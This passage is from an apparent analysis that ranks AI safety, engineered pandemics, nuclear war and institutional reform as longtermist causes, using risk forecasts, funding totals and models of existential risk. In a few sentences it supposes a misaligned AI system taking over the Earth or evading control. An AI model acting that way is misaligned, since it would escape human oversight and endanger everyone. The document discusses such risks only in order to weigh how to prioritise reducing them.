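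International reform presents a harder choice. Preventing pandemics or controlling AI probably requires governments to act together, and a stronger world authority could make them do so. But if a bad regime ever took control of that authority, fewer places would be beyond its reach. Agreements between separate states, such as inspection treaties, avoid some of this danger, but any state can leave or refuse to join.

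## How the ranking changes with the estimates and assumptions

The ranking of the four causes depends on guesses about how likely each danger is, how far funding can reduce it, and how long humanity would last if it survived these dangers. Changing one guess at a time makes it easier to see which ones determine the order.

### Equal cuts at equal cost

If the same sum of money would cut the probability of any one danger by 1% in relative terms, the value of spending it on a danger depends only on how likely that danger is. In each row of the table, spending on the least likely of the three dangers has a value of 1. The last column shows the value of a reform that cuts all three probabilities by 1%.

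| Estimates | AI | Engineered pandemics | Nuclear war | Every danger at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe | 100 | 33 | 1 | 167 |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 38 | 1 | 7 | 100 |
| Specialists, extinction | 5.5 | 1.8 | 1 | 11 |
| Superforecasters, catastrophe | 2.7 | 1 | 5 | 11 |
| Specialists, catastrophe | 4 | 1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |

AI ranks first among the three dangers in every row except the superforecasters' forecasts of catastrophe, which put nuclear war first. Second place is much less certain. Ord's estimates and the specialists' forecasts of extinction put pandemics second, while the superforecasters' forecasts of extinction put nuclear war second, at seven times the risk from pandemics. 80,000 Hours' estimates don't settle which is second, because its range for biological extinction runs from 1 in 10,000, the same as its figure for nuclear war, to 1 in 100.

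A reform that cut every risk by 1% would beat a 1% cut in AI risk alone in all five rows, but a reform with an effect that large is hard to find.

*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) makes a general case for concentrating on the largest danger. In its example, one source carries a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 100,000 and the next largest carries 1 in 10 billion, so cutting the larger risk by a tenth would do more good than halving all the others. Ord's figures fit this pattern for AI and nuclear war, because a 1% cut in AI risk reduces total risk as much as eliminating nuclear risk. They don't fit when AI is compared with all the other dangers combined, because cutting AI risk by a tenth removes one percentage point and halving the others removes more than three.

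The ranking also depends on the end date of the forecasts. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* lists the superforecasters' median estimates for three dates.

| By | AI catastrophe | Nuclear catastrophe | AI extinction | Nuclear extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.0001% | 0.001% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 1.83% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 4% | 0.38% | 0.074% |

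In 2022, superforecasters thought nuclear war was ten times as likely as AI to end humanity by 2030, but they expected AI to be the greater danger by 2050. AI has since progressed much faster than they expected, so the AI figures for the earlier dates most need revision. AI specialists at the time put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35%, 35 times the superforecasters' figure.

### What the next dollar adds

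Equal cuts rarely cost the same, partly because the dangers have attracted such different amounts of money. A simple way to allow for this is to assume that each doubling of spending removes the same share of any danger. An extra dollar then matters less the more people already spend, and its value is proportional to

**probability of the catastrophe ÷ current spending.**

For AI safety, Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 philanthropic funders with expected 2026 grants of about $1.85 billion in total. Manifund, a grantmaking platform, warns that many of the numbers are best guesses and that some money appears twice. The forecast for Longview fell from $350 million in an earlier version to $200 million in the November one. For engineered pandemics, the table below uses $1.5 billion, the middle of 80,000 Hours' range. For nuclear war, it uses both of 80,000 Hours' totals,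 roughly $1 billion including useful government spending and $30 million from philanthropists alone. The table sets the value of an extra dollar for AI safety at 1.

| Estimates | Engineered pandemics | Nuclear war, with government money | Nuclear war, philanthropy only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.03 | 0.36 | 12 |
| Specialists, extinction | 0.41 | 0.34 | 11 |
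| Superforecasters, catastrophe | 0.46 | 3.5 | 116 |
| Specialists, catastrophe | 0.31 | 1.2 | 41 |

The ranking depends more on which of the two nuclear totals is used than on whether the probabilities come from Ord or the superforecasters. With Ord's probabilities and the larger total, nuclear work would have to be 54 times as tractable as AI safety to rank equally, meaning that doubling spending would have to remove 54 times as large a share of the danger. With the smaller total, it would have to be only 1.6 times as tractable. With the superforecasters' extinction medians, it would have to be 2.8 times as tractable on the larger total, but on the smaller one it ranks ahead even if the two are equally tractable.

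The smaller total is a fairer comparison in one way, since the AI figure also counts only philanthropy. If AI companies and governments spend as much again on safety, the figures for pandemics and for nuclear war with government money should double. But the smaller total can also exaggerate how much nuclear funding depends on a few donors. A forecasting question, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, gives $83.7 million for 2018 and $27.2 million for 2021. Counting only philanthropy, the value of an extra dollar tripled in those three years, but it rose by only about 5% if a steady $1 billion from governments is included. Which total is more appropriate depends on the grant. Grants to independent critics of nuclear policy pay for work that governments won't fund, and Toma (2022) estimated that the MacArthur Foundation's exit would leave a gap of only about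 $5 million a year.

No one has published a comparable total for institutional reform. 80,000 Hours guesses that the field has 100 to 1,000 full-time workers. If each costs $200,000 a year, the field spends between $20 million and $200 million a year. On Ord's probabilities, doubling that spending would match doubling AI safety spending if it reduced every risk by between 1/150 and 1/15 of the percentage by which the AI money reduces AI risk. That is modest compared with the requirement for nuclear work. It is very hard to say whether reform meets it, because most of what people in the field change has no bearing on extinction.

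#### How quickly the comparison changes

Growth in AI funding has changed the comparison more than any new estimate of the danger. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* cites about $50 million of spending on catastrophic AI risk in 2020. If pandemic spending had been $1.5 billion then as well, Ord's probabilities would have made an extra dollar for AI safety worth 90 times as much as an extra dollar for pandemics. With Manifund's totals, the ratio falls to about 8 in 2025 and 2.4 in 2026.

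With the same probabilities, pandemics would rank above AI once AI safety received more than $4.5 billion a year. This could happen soon. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets, according to the technology news site TNW. If they gave away a tenth of that each year, about 7% of the resulting $37 billion would bring AI safety funding to the threshold. The same donors might also fund biosecurity.

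All this assumes that a doubling has the same effect in every field. A field where people already know what to buy, such as respirators or DNA screening, may get more from a doubling than one where researchers are still looking for a method that works. But better systems to experiment on may have offset some of the diminishing returns in AI safety.

### Doubts that lower every cause

Several of the best-known objections to longtermist calculations would lower the value of all four causes relative to global health without changing their order. The most important concerns how long humanity would last if it survives this century.

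*High risk, low reward* starts from a model in which every century has the same value and the same existential risk, and people can change only the risk in their own century. Halving that century's risk is then worth half a century of human life, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. Halving a larger risk prevents more danger now, but the future it saves is likely to be shorter because every later century carries the same larger risk.

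When there are several dangers, the value of reducing one depends on its share of the total risk. On Ord's figures, AI accounts for 10 of about 16.7 percentage points, so a 1% cut in AI risk is worth 0.6% of a century. If all the other dangers were twice as likely, the same cut would be worth only 0.43% of a century, because people who escaped an AI catastrophe would be more likely to die in a different catastrophe soon afterwards. A lasting total risk of one in six shortens the expected future to about six centuries. This makes every cause about 1,700 times less valuable than it would be with a safe million years ahead, but doesn't change the order of the causes.

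AI safety could still beat global health by a wide margin. With ten billion people alive, 0.6% of a century is 6 billion years of life. If $1 billion bought a 1% cut in AI risk, each of those years would cost 17 cents, against about $100 through the best health charities. A 1% cut in nuclear risk at the same price would cost about $17 per year of life. The comparison with global health therefore depends on whether the 1% is anywhere near right. AI safety would match those charities if $1 billion removed 0.0017% of the risk, and nuclear work would if it removed 0.17%. Published guesses about AI safety's effect differ by a factor of 5,000, so its roughly 600-fold advantage is less secure than it looks.

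Assuming that later centuries will be better or more populous raises the value of reducing risk, but mostly for people who think the risk is low. If value grows linearly over the centuries, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth 0.5 present centuries, and the same cut in a 0.2% risk is worth 50. If value grows with the square of time, the figures are 4.5 and about 50,000.

Models that include space settlement have the same difficulty. Thorstad discusses one by Christian Tarsney in which humanity spreads through the galaxy at a tenth of the speed of light. In that model, a $1 million attempt to prevent extinction does more good than spending on global health only if the risk is below about 1.3% per century. If settlers spend a thousand years filling each planet before moving on, Thorstad finds that the threshold falls to about 0.15%.

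Discount rates and shrinking populations also lower the value of all four causes roughly equally. The main exception is that a high discount rate favours work on whichever danger comes soonest.

### If safe AI ends the danger

The time of perils hypothesis, that existential risk will soon fall to a permanently low level, can bring back the enormous future. Suppose the danger lasts *N* centuries with a risk of *r* in each, and a safe future worth *V* follows. If *v* is the value of one century, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth

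**f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × V**

The part before the plus sign is the gain during the dangerous centuries, which is always less than the value of one century. The rest is the extra chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of safety. *High risk, low reward* calculates the value, in centuries of human life, of a 10% cut to a starting risk of 20%.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
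|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The period of high risk has to be short, and the risk afterwards has to be tiny. If the high-risk period lasts 50 centuries, humanity will almost certainly die out before it ends, whatever anyone does now. For humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of reaching Bostrom's billion-year future, the risk must be below two in a million in every century. Millions of generations would each have to keep the risk down for the sake of those that follow.

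#### Why would the risk fall?

Thorstad examines three reasons for expecting existential risk to fall and finds them all too weak. One is that humanity will become wiser, but he replies that nobody has explained how this would reduce the risk enough. For example, if all countries acted as one, they would consider the whole world's losses rather than only their own. But several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so they would give existential risk at most 20 times as much weight as they do now.

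An economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner is stronger. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments available, but points out that consumption drives the risk in Aschenbrenner's model, whereas AI and engineered pandemics become more dangerous as technology advances. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system for pushing asteroids away from the Earth could push one towards it. The model also assumes that societies divide their resources in the best possible way, which longtermists deny.

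Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but these make up very little of Ord's estimate of total existential risk. An engineered pathogen could travel to Mars with the colonists, and a few settlers there would be very unlikely to stop an AI system that had taken over the Earth. Colonies around distant stars might be safe from each other's disasters, but they probably won't exist for many thousands of years.

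The remaining argument appeals to AI. Its supporters think that an aligned system much more capable than people could detect pandemics, prevent wars and block any misaligned rival. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, limited his conclusion to arguments that do not appeal to AI, and *High risk, low reward* also sets this argument aside as too large for one paper.

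*Charting the precipice* (Bernard, 2023) lists 18 premises that a strong version of this argument may need. If all were necessary, independent and 50% likely, the probability that they are all true would be about 0.0004%. At 75% each, it would be 0.56%. Bernard warns that the premises are correlated and that some may be unnecessary, but still recommends giving the whole argument a low probability.

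Most of the premises on the list don't affect the comparison between causes. Some describe the danger from AI, which the probability estimates already include, and others are moral assumptions that apply to all four causes. The other five are about whether aligned AI would end the danger. It would have to be able to deal with the other risks, stop misaligned systems, stay aligned indefinitely, stay out of the hands of bad actors and foresee every unknown danger. At 50% each, these five probabilities multiply to 3%, and at 75% each they multiply to 24%, which is much higher but still low.

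#### Why this favours AI safety

If safe AI would end existential risk, AI safety rises in priority far more than the other causes. If such AI arrives in ten years, most of Ord's 10% for AI still counts, but only a tenth of his pandemic and nuclear risk does. Preventing a pandemic is also worth less, because people would still have to survive the arrival of AI before they were safe. A 1% cut in AI risk is then worth about 33 times as much as a 1% cut in pandemic risk, instead of three times. Compared with a 1% cut in nuclear risk, it is worth about 1,100 times as much, instead of 100 times.

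A longtermist may have to accept something close to these ratios even if AI is unlikely to bring lasting safety. Suppose there is a 1% chance that safe AI brings a million safe years, and a 99% chance that the risk stays at one in six per century. The unlikely scenario adds 100 centuries to the expected future, and the likely one adds about six. Around 94% of the value at stake then comes from the unlikely scenario. Anyone who maximises expected value should choose between causes mostly based on that scenario, unless other routes to lasting safety are about as likely.

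In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) uses similar reasoning to defend the value of preventing extinction. He supposes a 10% chance that humanity could ever bring the risk close to zero, and a 10% chance that nothing else would kill everyone first. These assumptions together make preventing extinction 100 times less valuable, which hardly matters if the future might hold 10⁵² people.

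Dividing by 100 can matter if the future is smaller. With 10¹⁴ future lives, the lowest of Greaves and MacAskill's figures, AI spending after the division still saves one life per $100, which is 40 times as good as malaria nets. Pandemic spending, which was already slightly worse than the nets, falls far behind them. One reader of the blogger's article objected that the case for longtermism now depends on superintelligence ending all other risks, which many people don't believe. Another doubted that the chance of a reward falls more slowly than its size grows, since in everyday life very large offers are usually worth less on average. People who distrust tiny chances of enormous gains therefore have a reason to reject the ratios of 33 and 1,100 as well.

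#### Lasting danger favours lasting reform

If the danger continues for many centuries, work with long-lasting effects becomes more valuable. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán calls how long the effects last "persistence". A law limiting computing power for AI might last five years, until the next government repeals it, while a shield against asteroids might work for thousands of years.

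At a constant risk of 20% per century, *High risk, low reward* values a permanent 10% cut in every century's risk at five ninths of a century, 5.6 times as much as a cut that lasts for one century. At a constant risk of 1%, the permanent cut is worth about 110 times as much as the one-century cut. Institutional reform and arms control treaties are the causes most likely to benefit from the higher value of lasting cuts, since advocates hope the reforms and treaties will outlast the people who create them. But if AI will soon either destroy humanity or make it safe, a constitution that works well for 500 years has little advantage over an emergency rule that works for ten years. Longtermists who agree on the probabilities for this century can therefore still rank AI safety and institutional reform differently if they disagree about how soon the danger will end.

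### Counting only people alive today

Some people think that bringing happy people into existence has little or no value, and that extinction is therefore bad mainly for those it kills. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, estimated the value of preventing extinction on this view. He started from 7.6 billion people with an average of 32.5 years left to live. He assumed a 1% extinction risk over the century and that $1 billion a year would reduce that risk by one hundredth. After allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, he got an average cost of $9,200 per year of life. Rich countries pay more than that per year of life for health care, but the best global health charities can provide a year of life for about one ninetieth of that cost.

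A reader used assumptions more favourable to AI safety spending: a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within 50 years, and a single payment of $1 billion that removes 1% of that risk. The cost is then $125 per *life*, against roughly $5,000 for malaria nets. This differs so much from Lewis's result because he assumes that the same relative cut takes $1 billion every year, and that the risk is a tenth as high. Rejecting the value of future people does not settle whether to fund AI safety, because the empirical guesses matter more.

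It does change how the dangers compare, because deaths in catastrophes short of extinction now count as much as any others. The next table gives the cost of saving one life if $1 billion reduces each danger by 1% and eight billion people are alive. The percentages are the share of humanity that dies, on average, in a catastrophe with survivors.

| Estimates | AI | Engineered pandemics | Nuclear war |
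|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, extinction only | $3,300 | $125,000 | $17,000 |
| Superforecasters, 10% die | $2,300 | $14,000 | $2,700 |
| Superforecasters, 30% die | $1,400 | $5,100 | $1,000 |
| Specialists, extinction only | $420 | $1,300 | $2,300 |
| Specialists, 10% die | $320 | $1,000 | $970 |
| Specialists, 30% die | $220 | $780 | $450 |

Counting smaller catastrophes makes nuclear work look up to 17 times as good on the superforecasters' figures, and moves it into first place if those catastrophes kill 30% of people. On the specialists' figures, it moves nuclear war from third place to second. Ord gives a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war. If such a war killed half of humanity, the expected loss would be 2.5% of everyone alive, which would raise nuclear war from a hundredth of his figure for AI to a quarter.

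People who hold this view should also care more about the next few decades, because most people alive now will have died of other causes by 2100. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* calculates what a 1% cut in risk by 2050 would be worth to the US government, valuing each American life at $7 million and discounting by 3% a year. Cutting catastrophic risk would be worth $21 billion for nuclear war and $8.4 billion for AI, while cutting extinction risk would be worth $1.1 billion for nuclear war and $3.4 billion for AI. Reducing the risk from nuclear war is worth more overall, but only if AI develops as slowly as the superforecasters expect.

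Institutional reform is harder to rank because it includes different kinds of reform. If future people don't count morally, offices that represent future generations lose much of their purpose, but reforms that help governments handle wars and epidemics are still useful.

### If the population never recovers

Longtermists usually ignore catastrophes with survivors because they expect humanity to recover. In a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden question that assumption while accepting that all future lives count equally. Citing their work, Thorstad suggests that wars and famines may have an effect on the number of future people within a factor of 10 to 100 of extinction's.

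Their argument depends on what determines how many children people have. If it is mainly culture, a disaster that kills half of humanity leaves every later generation half as large as it would have been. The population may grow again, but from a lower starting point. If wages and wealth matter too, the result depends on what else the disaster destroys. A nuclear war that killed half the people and wrecked half the factories, houses and machines would leave each survivor with about as much capital as before. Wages would be similar, so families would have about as many children as before, and the population would remain half as large as it would have been without the war.

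Humanity does recover after a catastrophe in Thomas Malthus's older model, where food and land limit the population, because survivors have more land each and raise larger families until they reach the limit again. But in this model, anything that permanently increases the supply of land or other resources also permanently increases the population, so preventing extinction still isn't the only way to have a huge effect on the future.

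If the population never recovers, longtermists can also use the table of losses for present people, because a war that kills 30% of people also removes 30% of all future lives. With the superforecasters' medians and an average toll of 30%, the expected loss of future lives is 1.25% from nuclear war and 0.9% from AI. With the specialists' medians, AI still ranks first, but nuclear war comes second. This assumption raises the priority of nuclear disarmament more than any other change to the long-run model, because the case for disarmament no longer depends on the small chance that a war kills everyone.

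Alexandrie and Eden also describe an alternative outside the four causes. Saving a life with malaria nets and giving the community enough capital to support one more person would cost about $45,000. If the effect on population lasted forever, $100 would add about 275 billion future lives, given Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of a total of 10²⁴. That is over 1,000 times their figure for pandemic spending, but only about a quarter of their figure for AI. The example is a useful test of the claim that only preventing extinction can have astronomical value. Alexandrie and Eden don't propose funding it, though, and it is a poor guide to where to give because it requires today's patterns of family life to hold for as long as humanity exists. A few centuries of different customs, or a future made up mainly of digital minds, would end the effect.

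### Survival or a better future

All these calculations assume that the future is worth having and that its quality is fixed. William MacAskill argues that improving the future, if humanity survives, may be as important as securing survival. The expected value of the future is the chance that humanity survives multiplied by how good the future is if it does, so we can increase it by raising either one.

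Ord estimates existential risk at one in six. If a surviving civilisation would achieve only 20% of what it could, a number invented for illustration, the expected value of the future is 16.7% of the best possible. Removing all existential risk would raise this to 20%. Making a surviving future as good as possible, without changing the risk, would raise it to 83%, a gain 20 times as large. The two gains would be equal if a surviving civilisation achieved about 83% of what it could, and above that level removing the risk would add more value.

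Bernard mentions that settlers might take factory farming to other planets, and that an AI system that faithfully served its owners might create vast numbers of unhappy digital workers. If such suffering outweighed the good in the future, preventing extinction would do harm. This possibility most weakens the case for work on pandemics and nuclear war, since the long-run value of that work comes mainly from keeping humanity alive. It most strengthens the case for institutional reform, particularly safeguards against permanent dictatorship. The case for AI safety could become stronger or weaker, depending on the kind of work. Methods that make a system obey its owner protect against a takeover by the system but not against a cruel owner, while work on who controls AI and which values it serves could improve both humanity's chances of survival and the future that follows.

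It may be unclear how to achieve a large possible gain. Stockpiling respirators is a fairly clear way to help people survive, but people disagree deeply about what a good future would be. Improvements also have to last. A reform that makes the next century 1% better and then fades is worth a hundredth of one century, about the same as a 1% cut in total risk if the level of danger is constant. To compete with preventing extinction over a million years, a reform would have to influence values or institutions that later generations could not easily change, and if that influence turned out to be a mistake, it would last just as long.
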